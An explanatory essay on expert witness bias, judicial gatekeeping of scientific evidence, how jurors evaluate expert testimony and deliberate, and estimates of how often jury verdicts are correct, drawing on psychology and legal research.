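Adversarial allegiance is the tendency of experts to reach opinions that favour the side that hired them. It is easy to observe in American hearings on whether to keep sex offenders confined after their sentences end, because psychologists for the two sides often score the same man on the same checklist. On one such checklist, the Psychopathy Checklist–Revised (PCL-R), the evaluator rates traits such as lack of remorse and adds up a score between 0 and 40. *Do PCL-R Scores from State or Defense Experts Best Predict Future Misconduct* (Boccaccini, Turner and colleagues, 2012) cites a comparison in which the state's experts scored the same offenders more than 0.83 standard deviations higher than the defence's experts did. Across a wider set of American cases, prosecution evaluators reported scores 7 points higher than defence evaluators did, according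 to Palo Alto University's *Rapid Growth of PCL-R Use in U.S. Courts*. By comparison, the average score in those cases was only about 3 points above the average for male prisoners in North America.

These gaps could arise even if working for one side never changed an expert's mind, because a lawyer can consult several experts and call only the most favourable. Suppose, using invented numbers, that unbiased experts would give an offender 25 points on average, with a standard deviation of 5. If each side consults two of them and calls the one it prefers, the prosecution's witness will report about 28 on average and the defence's about 22.

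Experts also choose their cases. In *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, Neal (2016) surveyed 206 forensic psychologists who worked in places with the death penalty. Most (68 percent) would accept work on a capital case from the prosecution, the defence or the court. Another 9 percent would work for the defence but not the prosecution, and none would do the reverse. The 9 percent, only 18 people, opposed the death penalty more strongly than those who would work for any of the three.

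To separate the effect of hiring from these kinds of selection, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues deceived 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists about who had hired them (*Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, 2013). According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*, the experts attended a two-day workshop and in return agreed to work as paid consultants on what they thought was a large batch of real cases. Weeks later, each expert met a lawyer who claimed to represent either the prosecution or the defence, and then scored four offenders using the same four files as everyone else.

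The experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher scores. *An Empirical Test of the Adversarial Allegiance Effect When Evaluating Interrogation Coerciveness* (Short, 2024) reports that the statistically significant differences on the psychopathy checklist ranged from 0.55 to 0.85 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.85 means that a randomly chosen prosecution expert would score the offender higher than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the two groups scored alike. On the Static-99R, a risk scale based mostly on facts such as age and previous convictions, the differences ranged from 0.14 to 0.42 and could have been chance. The checklist presumably leaves experts more room to favour one side, because they have to judge traits such as remorse.

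Allegiance may be stronger in real cases, since experts there spend much longer with the lawyers and the two sides often give them different information. But the experiment had no neutral group, so it can't show whether the prosecution's experts shifted their scores, the defence's did or both. Not every expert leaned towards the side that hired them. Murrie and Boccaccini later sent the participants their scores, and Murrie said in Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* that the participants still typically thought people in other kinds of jobs were most vulnerable to allegiance.

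Later experiments have found allegiance less consistently. McAuliff and Arter (2016) asked experts to evaluate a police interview with an allegedly abused child. Those hired by the prosecution made a larger share of statements favouring the prosecution. Despite its title, Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed* notes that this effect was more likely when the evidence was not blatantly flawed. Blatant flaws may limit how far experts can favour the side that hired them.

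Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, gave an ambiguous case of alleged child sexual abuse to 159 psychologists and psychology students in Germany. Each believed that one party had asked for their opinion, either the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court. The three groups did not differ significantly in how credible they rated the allegation. However, the defence's experts put more weight on evidence against the allegation than the alleged victim's experts did. The defence's experts also found the case easier than the court's experts did, perhaps because the defence's letter mentioned only the weaknesses in the allegation. Otzipka and Volbert add that two earlier teams shared the same set of materials, but only one of them produced allegiance (experts favouring the side that hired them).

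Simple remedies have not worked well so far. Otzipka and Volbert had about half of their participants fill in a matrix comparing each piece of evidence with three explanations of the allegation, but this made no significant difference. Short reminded some participants of an expert's duty to the court, which did not reduce allegiance either, although with only 38 participants the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

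### Judges as gatekeepers

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court required federal trial judges to check that scientific testimony is relevant and reliable before a jury hears it. It suggested they consider whether a test could show the theory to be false, whether other scientists had reviewed the research, how often the method produces errors and whether the field generally accepts the method. Many courts had previously relied on general acceptance alone. Later decisions extended the *Daubert* standard to all expert testimony. The Court expected cross-examination, opposing evidence and instructions on the burden of proof to limit the damage from any bad science that judges admitted.

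Applying this standard requires some understanding of how research goes wrong. Suppose a scientist exposes rats to a chemical and many develop cancer. Without a control group of unexposed rats, no one can tell how many would have developed it anyway. If there is a control group but the exposed rats are older, their age is a confound, a second difference that could explain the result. Experimenter bias could arise if the person counting the tumours knows which rats received the chemical.

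Kovera and McAuliff (2000) tested whether judges in Florida notice flaws in an expert's research. The judges read about a psychologist who wanted to testify in a sexual harassment case about her research on how sexually suggestive material affects men's behaviour towards women at work. Some read about a sound study, and others about a version that lacked a control group, had a confound or risked experimenter bias. The judges were equally willing to admit the testimony whichever version they read, and rarely mentioned the flaws when they explained their decisions. Palo Alto University's *Is cross-examination an effective means to educate jurors* describes a national survey in which 91 percent of state judges thought the gatekeeping role was appropriate, but only 52 percent thought their education had prepared them for it.

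When Kovera and colleagues gave lawyers the same descriptions, 95 percent said they would ask the judge to exclude the testimony, whatever the quality of the study. Most said they routinely did this with any expert who hurt their case. Because lawyers would object either way, their objections don't help a judge identify weak research.

Chorn and Kovera (2019) found much the same when they asked 111 judges and 95 lawyers about an intelligence test instead of a study. The lawyers rated an unreliable test as worse science than a reliable one, but this did not affect whether they would try to exclude it. The judges' decisions did not depend on the test's quality either.

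### The flaws jurors notice

If a judge admits flawed research, jurors have to notice the flaws themselves. McAuliff, Kovera and Nunez (2009) tested mock jurors on three flaws in an expert's study. The jurors were sensitive to a missing control group but not to a confound or experimenter bias. *I Spy with My Little Eye* (McAuliff and Duckworth, 2010) found the same pattern among 223 people eligible for jury service, who read about a child sexual abuse case in which the defence's expert had studied children's memory. They rated the sound study above the one without a control group, but not above the versions with a confound or experimenter bias.

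Jurors may notice a missing control group more easily than a confound because it's obvious to ask what a result is being compared with. To spot a confound, they have to think of an explanation that the expert hasn't mentioned. Some jurors are also more willing to make the effort, and Kovera reports in *Expert Evidence* that people who enjoy demanding thought seem to understand missing control groups better.

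Jurors may also trust the judge to have checked the science. In research that Chorn and Kovera cite, people were less critical of scientific evidence in a trial than in other settings. This is a serious problem if the judge admitted the evidence expecting the jury to catch any mistakes.

Noticing a flaw also doesn't necessarily change a verdict. *How methodological cues shape trust in psychological research and legal judgements* (2026) reports that research quality had no effect on judgements of guilt. But its participants read short case summaries in which the research always pointed towards innocence, and they heard no opposing evidence or argument, so the result is weak evidence about what jurors would do in a trial.

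### Better judgement or general doubt

An opposing expert can point out what the jurors have missed. Ideally, jurors then get better at telling strong evidence from weak, which is called sensitisation. But they may instead become more sceptical of all expert evidence, which is much less useful. The invented figures in this table show the difference.

| What jurors hear | Believe an expert with a sound study (%) | Believe an expert with a flawed study (%) | Difference (points) |
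| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One expert | 70 | 60 | 10 |
| An opponent who sensitises them | 70 | 30 | 40 |
| An opponent who causes general doubt | 45 | 35 | 10 |

In both lower rows, the opposing expert stops many jurors from believing a flawed study, so researchers who tested only flawed studies could mistake general doubt for an ability to spot flaws. Researchers also have to test a sound study and see whether jurors still believe it.

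General doubt can still reduce errors. If half of all experts rely on flawed studies, jurors in the table make the wrong choice about an expert 45 percent of the time, with or without general doubt. If 80 percent do, doubt reduces the error rate from 54 percent to 39 percent. If only 20 percent do, doubt raises it from 36 percent to 51 percent. So the value of a generally sceptical jury depends on how much flawed science judges admit. Sensitisation gives an error rate of 30 percent in all three cases.

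Levett and Kovera (2008) tested both possibilities with a trial transcript. They varied the quality of the research behind the defence expert's testimony and whether the prosecution called an expert. Some of the prosecution's experts criticised the defence expert's methods and others gave more standard testimony. Jurors convicted more often when the prosecution called an expert. The soundness of the defence expert's research made no difference, and neither did the opposing expert's criticism of it. The jurors had become doubtful of all expert testimony and were no better at spotting the flawed research.

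Kovera attributes this to two rules of thumb. Jurors may treat experts as "hired guns" who will support whoever pays them, and they may assume that if two experts disagree, scientists in general do too. The first rule is fairly reasonable, given the evidence for allegiance. The second is less reliable, because a court may hear one expert from each side whether the field is evenly split or nearly unanimous. Jurors who can't follow the science may still have no better option than to discount both experts. Boudreau and McCubbins's participants also gained little from two paid experts who contradicted each other on hard maths problems.

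Opposing experts have done better when they made the flaw easier to follow. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*, Kovera describes an experiment by Jones and Kovera (2015) in which the opposing expert used a visual demonstration to show jurors the problems with the other expert's study and explain why they undermined his conclusions. This sensitised the jurors to those problems. Austin and Kovera (2015) found that a scientifically informed cross-examination could also help jurors recognise a missing control group.

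Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene (2017), in *Individual versus group decision making*, tested cross-examination in a trial that already had an opposing expert. They had 192 students, in juries of six, listen to a recorded trial about a worker who blamed his colon cancer on industrial chemicals called PCBs. One side's expert had found that PCBs caused cancer in rats, and the other side's had found no link. The researchers alternated which side had the sound study. The other study had no control group, gave the rats unrealistic doses and had not been peer reviewed.

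In every trial, the lawyers questioned both experts about their credentials, their fees and how often they testified for the same side. In half of the trials, a lawyer also questioned the weaker expert about the flaws in his study. The questions about flaws lowered the weaker expert's credibility without making jurors doubt the stronger one. After deliberation, jurors who had heard these questions rated the weaker expert's credibility at 3.5 out of 6, compared with 4.4 among the other jurors. They rated the stronger expert's at 5.1, compared with 4.8.

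Before deliberation, though, the jurors who had heard about the flaws rated the two experts almost equally, at about 4.5 each. The difference emerged only after they had discussed the case. Only 13 of the 32 juries in the whole experiment reached the verdict that matched the better study. The others chose the opposite verdict or failed to agree within half an hour.

Cross-examination has failed when the flaw was harder to understand. Chorn and Kovera's 192 mock jurors heard an expert describe an intelligence test she had given. In one version, she admitted under cross-examination that her results could be biased because she had tested only children the school already thought might need remedial classes. In another, she said the test had only average reliability. Neither admission helped jurors tell the weaker testing from the sound testing. Kovera, McAuliff and Hebert (1999) had found that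 cross-examination did not help jurors recognise a study that failed to measure what it was supposed to. Real cross-examiners would probably do worse, since the lawyers in Kovera's research rarely planned to ask about such flaws and questioned the sound study as often as the flawed ones.

### Who gains when experts cancel out

Mitchell and Garrett (2021), in *Battling to a draw*, studied the use of an opposing expert in a field that jurors tend to trust. They showed 1,716 jury-eligible adults a mock robbery trial, with or without a fingerprint expert for the prosecution. In some versions, the defence called an opposing expert. CSAFE, the forensic statistics centre that funded the research, summarises the results in *Battling to a Draw* (2025).

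| Expert testimony | Votes to convict (%) |
| --- | --- |
| No fingerprint evidence | 24 |
| Prosecution expert only | 76 |
| Defence expert explains that fingerprint comparison is subjective | 58 |
| Defence expert finds the print too poor to compare | 38 |
| Defence expert says the print is not the defendant's | 32 |

The prosecution's expert added 52 percentage points to the conviction rate. A general warning about the method removed about a third of that effect. An opposing expert who had examined the same print and disagreed removed most of it. Jurors may find it easier to accept that an examiner made a mistake in one case when a second examiner has looked at the print.

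The response also depended on which error jurors feared more, mainly when the defence expert's result was inconclusive. When the expert called the print too poor to compare, jurors who thought wrongful acquittals were worse put the chance of guilt at 69 percent on average, while those who thought wrongful convictions were worse put it at 55 percent. When the expert instead said that the print belonged to someone else, the two groups were close together, at 52 and 48 percent.

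When the fingerprint experts cancelled each other out, the result strongly favoured the defence, because the prosecution had to prove guilt and its other evidence persuaded few people. In Levett and Kovera's experiment, the same outcome helped the prosecution, because jurors stopped believing the defendant's expert. When two experts cancel each other out, this helps the side that would probably have won if neither had testified.

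When opposing experts cancel each other out, the side without the burden of proof benefits. In a lawsuit over a toxic chemical, that is usually the manufacturer, because the injured person has to prove that the chemical caused the illness. *A scientist's take on scientific evidence in the courtroom* (2023) argues that parties sometimes present junk science to create uncertainty. A manufacturer doing this doesn't need jurors to believe its expert, as long as they stop believing the injured person's expert.

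Like the studies of better lawyers, Mitchell and Garrett's experiment can't show whether verdicts became more accurate, because it did not vary whether the defendant had really left the print. An honest second examination would probably make verdicts more accurate, but testimony from an expert willing to clear any defendant would not.

### Neutral experts, joint testimony and training

Courts can instead appoint an expert whom neither side has chosen. This removes the pressure to please a client and stops lawyers from shopping for a favourable opinion. In Otzipka and Volbert's experiment, the experts working for the court fell between the other two groups in how they weighed the evidence, but did not differ significantly from either. A court-appointed expert may still bring strong opinions to the case, and the selection Neal found would remain if some experts refused certain kinds of work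 altogether.

The greater risk is that the court will defer to a neutral expert who is wrong. Short describes a survey by Blais (2015) in which 75 Canadian judges read partial court transcripts that included an expert's assessment of an offender's risk. Of these judges, 77 percent relied heavily on the expert's opinion and accepted it without disagreement, and only one disregarded it completely. Such deference may be sensible when the expert is right, but it leaves little protection against a mistake. A court that appoints its own expert would still need someone with a reason to look for the expert's errors, as partisan experts do now.

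Another approach keeps the parties' experts but makes them talk to each other. Lawyers call this concurrent expert evidence, or "hot tubbing". Butt's *Concurrent Expert Evidence in the United States* explains that the Australian version often has two stages. The experts meet before the trial and write a joint report on where they agree and disagree. They then testify together on the remaining disagreements, and may question each other before taking questions from the judge and lawyers. Each expert can therefore be questioned by someone who understands the subject, which a cross-examining lawyer often doesn't.

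Perillo, Perillo and colleagues (2021) tested whether joint reports and testimony reduce allegiance. Clinicians and advanced doctoral students evaluated whether a defendant was criminally responsible, in a simulation that ran from the first review of the evidence through to testimony. Prosecution experts rated the defendant 1.87 standard deviations more responsible than defence experts did, and joint reports and testimony made almost no difference to this gap.

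That gap is much larger than the one Murrie and colleagues found, but it doesn't show that hiring has a larger effect. Perillo and colleagues placed participants on the side their existing attitudes favoured, so the figure combines allegiance with the kind of selection that Neal studied. This probably makes the figure more realistic, since experts with strong views may end up working for the side that shares them. But only 48 of the original 93 participants reached the testimony stage, so a small improvement would have been hard to detect.

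Joint testimony might still help judges and jurors, even if the experts don't change their minds. A judge could see which claims an expert gives up when a colleague challenges them, and the joint report could shorten the list of questions to decide. There is less evidence on juries. The Civil Jury Project (2016) reported that Australian courts did not use joint testimony in jury trials and that there were no empirical studies of its use in the United States. It also described a simpler change: having opposing experts testify one after the other, instead of days or weeks apart, so that jurors can compare them more easily. That seems easy to try, but there were no American studies of it either.

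Courts could also teach jurors enough science to judge the experts themselves. Kovera points out that many doctoral programmes in psychology require semester-long courses in research methods, so jurors are unlikely to learn the same skills during a trial. The visual demonstration in Jones and Kovera's experiment aimed only to help jurors understand the flaws in one study. Chorn and Kovera also recommend training judges and lawyers, perhaps through the continuing education courses that many already take. Unlike a juror, who may never need the training again, a judge could use it in many trials.

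## How juries deliberate

In Salerno and colleagues' toxic-chemicals trial, jurors who had heard about the flaws in one expert's study rated the two experts differently only after discussing the case. If discussion usually worked that well, courts could tolerate a lot of confusion among individual jurors. How well it works depends on how jurors understood the evidence beforehand and on whether argument can settle the question.

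### Turning evidence into a story

Jurors hear evidence in a jumbled order. A police officer may describe the end of a fight before a barman describes how it began, and perhaps nobody explains why it started. In *Evidence Evaluation in Complex Decision Making*, Pennington and Hastie (1986) proposed that jurors cope by arranging the evidence into a story and basing their verdict on it. Their "story model" has three stages. The juror first builds a story from the testimony and what he knows about how people behave, guessing at motives to fill the gaps. He then learns from the judge what each verdict requires, and finally chooses the verdict that best fits his story. To do so, he may have to decide whether a man pinned against a wall was "unable to escape", as the law of self-defence requires.

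Hastie and Pennington (1996) say in *The O.J. Simpson Stories* that a juror who thinks of several stories about what happened accepts the one that accounts for most of the evidence and is the most coherent. A coherent story doesn't contradict itself, matches the juror's idea of what usually happens and has no important parts missing, such as a motive. If a second story is also coherent, the juror becomes less sure of the first.

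True stories should do fairly well on these tests because they ought to fit the evidence. But what seems plausible to jurors depends on their experience. When O. J. Simpson stood trial for murder in 1995, his lawyers argued that a racist detective had planted blood to frame him. Hastie and Pennington suggest that Black Americans found this easier to believe than white Americans did because they knew of more cases of police misconduct, though they admit that their analysis of the trial is speculative.

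Pennington and Hastie also tested whether the order of the evidence affects the verdict. They used a real case in which one man, Johnson, killed another, Caldwell, after a quarrel outside a bar. The prosecution argued murder and the defence argued self-defence. Each side's evidence was presented either in the order of events ("story order") or witness by witness, roughly as in the original trial. OnFiction's *juries and stories* (2011) reports that 78 percent of participants voted guilty when only the prosecution's evidence was in story order, compared with 31 percent when only the defence's was.

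The order of the evidence therefore changed the conviction rate by 47 percentage points, though the facts stayed the same. When both sides used the same kind of order, the rate was in between, so a side seems to benefit from telling its story more clearly than its opponent. This is another reason to require equally able advocates when measuring the truth advantage.

*Implications of the Story Model for the Trial Judge's Behavior*, by Hastie and Pennington, warns judges that a consistent, plausible story can lead jurors to give too little weight to the credibility of its sources. Jurors may also neglect the law. *What's the story?* (Hastie, 2008) describes 20 students who thought aloud while deciding whether a company should pay punitive damages. Fifteen relied mainly on a story, and only one fully considered every legal requirement in the judge's instructions. Hastie also cites an experiment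 in which a weak defence story led to more guilty verdicts than no defence story. So a defence lawyer without a good story may do better to attack the prosecution's story.

### When one correct member is enough

Whether discussion corrects a bad story depends partly on demonstrability, the degree to which someone who has the right answer can show others that it is right. An arithmetic problem is highly demonstrable, while a question such as how much money would make up for a broken leg is not. Laughlin and Ellis (1986) listed four conditions for a fully demonstrable answer:

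- The group agrees on a system for settling the question, such as the rules of arithmetic.
- The group has enough information to find the answer within that system.
- Members who haven't found the answer know enough to recognise it when someone else proposes it.
- A member who has found it has the ability, motivation and time to explain it to the others.

Boudreau and McCubbins's hard maths problems probably didn't meet the third condition, since many participants couldn't follow the correct argument. The fourth condition can fail even when the problem is easy. Nate Meikle, quoted in the University of Kansas' *Task demonstrability a key component for how groups solve problems most effectively* (2022), points out that a group member may care more about pleasing the boss than getting the right answer.

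Demonstrability makes a large difference to how well a group does. Suppose five people work on a problem, and each has a 30 percent chance of solving it independently of the others. If one correct member can convince the rest, the group fails only when all five fail, so its chance of success is

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83.

If a correct member needs an ally before the others will listen, we also have to subtract the 36 percent chance that exactly one member is right. If the majority decides, at least three members must be right for the group to be right.

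| What the group needs | Chance that the group is right (%) |
| --- | --- |
| One correct member | 83 |
| Two correct members | 47 |
| A correct majority | 16 |

The same five people are much better than one person working alone under the first rule and much worse under the last.

Psychologists call the first rule "truth wins" and the second "truth-supported wins". According to *Group Problem Solving*, a set of University of Oregon lecture notes, groups generally follow the second rule on problems with correct answers, except on insight problems, where the answer seems obvious once somebody says it and one correct member is enough. On matters of judgement, the initial majority usually prevails.

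Groups may also find it easier to reject a wrong answer than to recognise a right one. *Collective Versus Individual Induction* (Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead, 1991) compared four-person groups with four people working separately on problems that required finding a hidden rule. The groups recognised correct rules about as well as the second-best individual, but rejected untenable rules as well as the best individual. This makes sense because one counterexample can refute a rule, while examples that fit it may also fit other rules.

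### Arguments against confidence

A member with the right answer might convince a group just by sounding sure of it. Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014), in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, tried to separate the effects of argument and confidence. In one of their puzzles, Paul, who is married, is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick, who is unmarried. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, and if she isn't, Paul is looking at her. Most people say that it's impossible to tell because they don't know whether Linda is married.

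Of the 166 people who gave the usual wrong answer, 39 percent switched to the right one after reading a short argument for it, based on an earlier participant's argument. Those most confident in the wrong answer were about as likely to switch as the others who gave it. None of the 19 people who had understood the puzzle switched after reading an argument for the wrong answer.

In a follow-up, participants read both arguments. Of the 50 who had been wrong, 42 percent switched to the right answer. The misleading argument therefore did little harm, perhaps because these participants had already thought of it themselves. Trouche and colleagues then changed the puzzle so that the argument for "yes" was no longer valid. Only one of the 26 people who had answered this version correctly changed her mind. People apparently responded to the argument's logic rather than its wording.

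Trouche and colleagues also had Swiss students discuss the original puzzle in groups of three to five. The share with the right answer rose from 22 percent to 63 percent. In all 11 groups in the analysis where at least one member had started with the right answer, the whole group adopted it, even though in four of them the most confident member had been wrong. (The analysis left out a group that had rejected a member's correct answer because a widower, for example, might count as neither married nor unmarried.)

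This is some of the best evidence that truth can win an argument, but other experiments have found a larger role for confidence. When Trouche and colleagues gave ten-year-olds a problem about buying and selling stamps, only 8 of the 13 groups with a correct member ended up with the right answer. Being right predicted the group's choice no better than being confident did. When Zarnoth and Sniezek (1997) had pairs of people solve easy maths problems, the more confident person was wrong in 12 pairs, and 7 of those pairs adopted the wrong answer. Aramovich and Larson (2013) found that the only group member with the right answer sometimes didn't share it if they weren't confident in it.

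Participants in Trouche and colleagues' experiments had no reason to keep defending a mistake. They could change an answer once they saw why it was wrong, whereas a lawyer whose argument fails has to find another one. The results may therefore apply better to deliberating jurors, who usually gain nothing from either verdict, than to lawyers.

### Facts that only one member knows

A group can also go wrong because nobody mentions the decisive facts. Stasser and Titus (1985) asked groups to choose between candidates in a mock election and gave each member only part of the information. Together, the members knew enough to identify the best candidate, but each person's share made that candidate look worse than a rival. The groups tended to choose whichever candidate most members had preferred at the start. Their discussions concentrated on facts everyone already knew and facts that supported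 members' existing preferences.

Shared facts are more likely to come up in discussion even if nobody is biased. Suppose each of four members has a 30 percent chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact known to all four has a 76 percent chance of coming up (1 − 0.7⁴), while a fact known to only one has a 30 percent chance.

Jurors all hear the same testimony, so they should have more information in common than a committee of specialists. But they notice and remember different parts of it, and one juror may know something useful about, say, night shifts or car repairs. The others have to decide whether to believe her. *Acceptance of Uncommon Information into Group Discussion* (1996) reports an experiment in which some groups could get written summaries of the facts during their discussion. Members' acceptance of an unfamiliar fact depended partly on whether they could check it this way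 and partly on how well they knew the topic. A juror who remembers a detail correctly is presumably easier to believe if the jury can ask for a transcript.

Jurors seem to correct each other better on facts than on law. *Jury Decision Making* (Devine, Clayton and colleagues, 2001) reviewed 206 studies of deliberating juries, most of them mock juries. It concluded that jurors were fairly good at reviewing the facts of a case and spotting factual errors, but often missed mistakes about the law and rarely corrected them. Laughlin and Ellis's third condition may explain this. Several jurors will usually remember what a witness said, but perhaps nobody in the room understands the judge's instructions well enough to recognise the correct reading.

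### The first ballot

Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel interviewed jurors from 225 real trials to study the effect of deliberation. In *The American Jury* (1966), they reported that the side with a majority on the first ballot won more than 90 percent of the time. Devine and colleagues found that later studies mostly agreed. They also combined results, mainly from mock juries, for each possible initial split. The table shows part of their results for juries of 12.

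| First preferences (guilty–not guilty) | Convicted (%) | Acquitted (%) | No verdict (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10–2 | 65 | 0 | 35 |
| 9–3 | 41 | 0 | 59 |
| 8–4 | 29 | 18 | 53 |
| 6–6 | 24 | 39 | 37 |
| 4–8 | 0 | 68 | 32 |
| 3–9 | 0 | 92 | 8 |
| 2–10 | 0 | 93 | 7 |

Each row covers between 13 and 38 juries, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Mock juries also fail to agree much more often than real ones, partly because researchers often give them only half an hour.

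Kalven and Zeisel concluded that deliberation hardly affects the outcome. But the first ballot sometimes comes after a long discussion. In one study, 28 percent of mock juries voted as soon as they entered the room, while 35 percent discussed the evidence at length first. A majority may also win because it has more arguments to offer. Stasser and colleagues (1984) set up mock juries with two-thirds majorities and, in some of them, had two members of the majority argue for the other verdict. Jurors' changes of mind tracked the number of arguments for each verdict rather than the initial split.

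Real jurors say that deliberation matters. In 1995, Arizona's Supreme Court decided to let jurors discuss the evidence during a trial and allowed researchers to study the effects. *A Jury of One* (Waters and Hans, 2009) describes a survey by Hannaford and colleagues of 1,385 jurors in 172 Arizona civil trials. Forty-six percent of the jurors said they had made up their minds during deliberation, far more than at any other stage.

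Waters and Hans used questionnaires from nearly 3,500 jurors in serious criminal trials in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington, D.C. About a quarter said they had changed their minds while deliberating. Jurors also said what verdict they would have given as a one-person jury, and in 38 percent of juries at least one member's answer differed from the jury's result. Of the 351 jurors who disagreed, 269 had gone along with the verdict anyway, and the rest had helped prevent one. Some jurors may have misread the question and reported what they thought before deliberating, so these figures could overstate how much disagreement remained at the end.

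### A tendency to acquit

Mock juries lean towards acquittal. An initial majority of eight to four won 68 percent of the time when it favoured acquittal, but only 29 percent of the time when it favoured conviction. Evenly split juries also acquitted more often than they convicted. The standard of proof probably explains some of this. One reasonable doubt is enough to acquit, so jurors who favour conviction have to answer every such doubt. As with the hidden rules in Laughlin and colleagues' experiment, it is easier to find a flaw in a theory than to rule out all the alternatives.

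This tendency is much less clear in real juries. In Waters and Hans's trials, large initial majorities for conviction won 89 percent of the time and large majorities for acquittal won 87 percent. *Explaining Jury Verdicts* (Devine, Olafson and colleagues, 2004) didn't find the expected asymmetry either. In another study, 71 percent of the 24 evenly split juries convicted.

Kerr and MacCoun (2012) argue in *Is the Leniency Asymmetry Really Dead?* that researchers have misinterpreted asymmetries of this kind. One difficulty is that Waters and Hans counted any majority of at least eight out of 12 as large. Majorities of 11 to one nearly always win whichever side they are on, so including them could hide an asymmetry among more evenly split juries. Waters and Hans did find that, among jurors who disagreed with the majority, 35 percent of those who privately favoured acquittal held out and prevented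 a verdict, compared with 12.5 percent of those who favoured conviction.

Jurors who favour conviction can hold out because many American states require unanimity for acquittals as well as for convictions. Povilonis (2026) questions this rule, pointing out that the Constitution requires unanimity only for convictions. Making acquittals easier would protect more innocent defendants but also free more guilty ones. A general tendency to acquit has the same effect, so it may suit a court that follows Blackstone's principle without making the court better at telling innocent defendants from guilty ones.

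### Why more jurors may not help

If the initial majority usually wins, a jury's accuracy depends heavily on how often that majority is right. The French mathematician Condorcet worked out in 1785 when adding voters should help. Suppose that an odd number *n* of jurors choose between two verdicts, and that each is right with probability *p*, independently of the others. The majority is right with probability

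Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*),

where *k* runs from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*, and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* jurors out of *n*. The Condorcet jury theorem says that if *p* is above one half, this probability rises towards 1 as the jury grows. If *p* is below one half, it falls towards 0. That is why majority rule did so badly for the five people who were each right 30 percent of the time. With 11 such people, the majority would be right only 8 percent of the time.

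The theorem assumes that jurors make their mistakes independently, which is unlikely when they have all heard the same witnesses. Suppose that in 70 percent of trials the evidence is a fair guide, and each juror has a 75 percent chance of being right. In the other 30 percent, a convincing liar testifies, and that chance falls to 25 percent. Each juror is right 60 percent of the time overall, but a larger jury helps much less than it would if the errors were independent.

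| Number of jurors | Majority right, independent errors (%) | Majority right, shared liar (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 60 | 60 |
| 11 | 75 | 69 |
| 101 | 98 | 70 |

With a shared liar, the majority is right at most 70 percent of the time, however many jurors there are. In the trials where the liar testifies, a larger jury is more likely than a single juror to reach the wrong verdict. This calculation leaves out discussion, which could help if one juror noticed a contradiction in the liar's story and could show it to the others.

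Jurors also share habits of thought. Bornstein and Greene (*Jury Decision Making*, 2011) believe that juries generally do a good job, but that their mistakes reflect universal features of human psychology. If most people trust a confident witness too much, most jurors will too. Choosing jurors with different backgrounds should help more with mistakes that depend on experience, such as misjudging how likely police are to plant evidence.

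Voting can also create shared errors. James Davis and colleagues (1988) had jurors in evenly split six-person mock juries vote one at a time. When the first three jurors all voted guilty in an early poll, the fourth, who had favoured acquittal, was five times as likely to switch as a juror in a group that voted simultaneously. Devine and colleagues suggest that judges could tell juries to discuss the evidence fully before voting, and then to vote in secret. Waters and Hans found that jurors who privately disagreed with the result were more likely to come from juries that had voted early, which fits the first suggestion. These jurors were also more likely to come from juries that had used secret ballots, but this doesn't show that secret ballots cause disagreement, because juries that are already divided may be more inclined to vote in secret.

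## How often verdicts are correct

A jury can discuss the evidence thoroughly and vote in secret but still convict an innocent person, and usually nobody finds out. Researchers have estimated how often juries are wrong by comparing their verdicts with judges' opinions and with evidence that became available later.

### How often judges agree with juries

For the main study in *The American Jury*, Kalven and Zeisel collected questionnaires from 555 judges about 3,576 criminal trials in the 1950s. The judges said how they would have decided each case without a jury. Leaving out trials in which the jury failed to agree, judge and jury reached the same verdict 80 percent of the time. (Kalven and Zeisel's better-known figure of 78 percent counts half of the hung juries as convictions and half as acquittals.)

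*Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* (Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues, 2005) repeated the comparison with 290 trials from 2000 and 2001. The National Center for State Courts, an American research organisation, had gathered the data in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington, D.C. It asked the judges to record their own verdicts before they heard the jury's. Judge and jury agreed in 77 percent of trials.

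| | Jury acquitted (%) | Jury convicted (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge would have acquitted | 12.8 | 5.5 |
| Judge would have convicted | 17.6 | 64.1 |

This is less impressive than it looks. The judges would have convicted 81.7 percent of the defendants, and the juries convicted 69.6 percent. If each had chosen defendants at random at those rates, they would have agreed in

0.817 × 0.696 + 0.183 × 0.304 ≈ 62 percent

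of the trials.

In 51 of the 67 disagreements between judge and jury, the jury acquitted someone the judge would have convicted. In the 1950s, the jury was more lenient in nearly nine disagreements in ten. Eisenberg and colleagues found little sign that complicated evidence or law explained the disagreements. They think judges need less evidence to convict. If so, judge and jury may often agree on the facts but reach different verdicts. For example, if both think a defendant is 88 percent likely to be guilty, a judge who requires 85 percent will convict, while a jury that requires 91 percent will acquit.

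### From agreement to accuracy

Judge and jury disagreed in 23 percent of the recent trials, so their error rates must average at least 11.5 percent. Estimating the actual average requires an assumption about how often both were wrong.

Spencer (2006), in *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts*, began with the simplest one, that judge and jury are equally accurate and make their mistakes independently. If each is right with probability *p*, both are right with probability *p*² and both are wrong with probability (1 − *p*)². The rate of agreement, *a*, is therefore

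*a* = *p*² + (1 − *p*)²,

and solving for *p* gives

*p* = (1 + √(2*a* − 1)) / 2.

An agreement rate of 77 percent implies that juries were right about 87 percent of the time. For Kalven and Zeisel's trials, the figure is 89 percent. The equation has a second solution, in which judge and jury are each right only 13 percent of the time. The agreement rate can't rule this out, because judges and juries who were nearly always wrong would agree just as often. But it would mean that courts could become more accurate by reversing every verdict.

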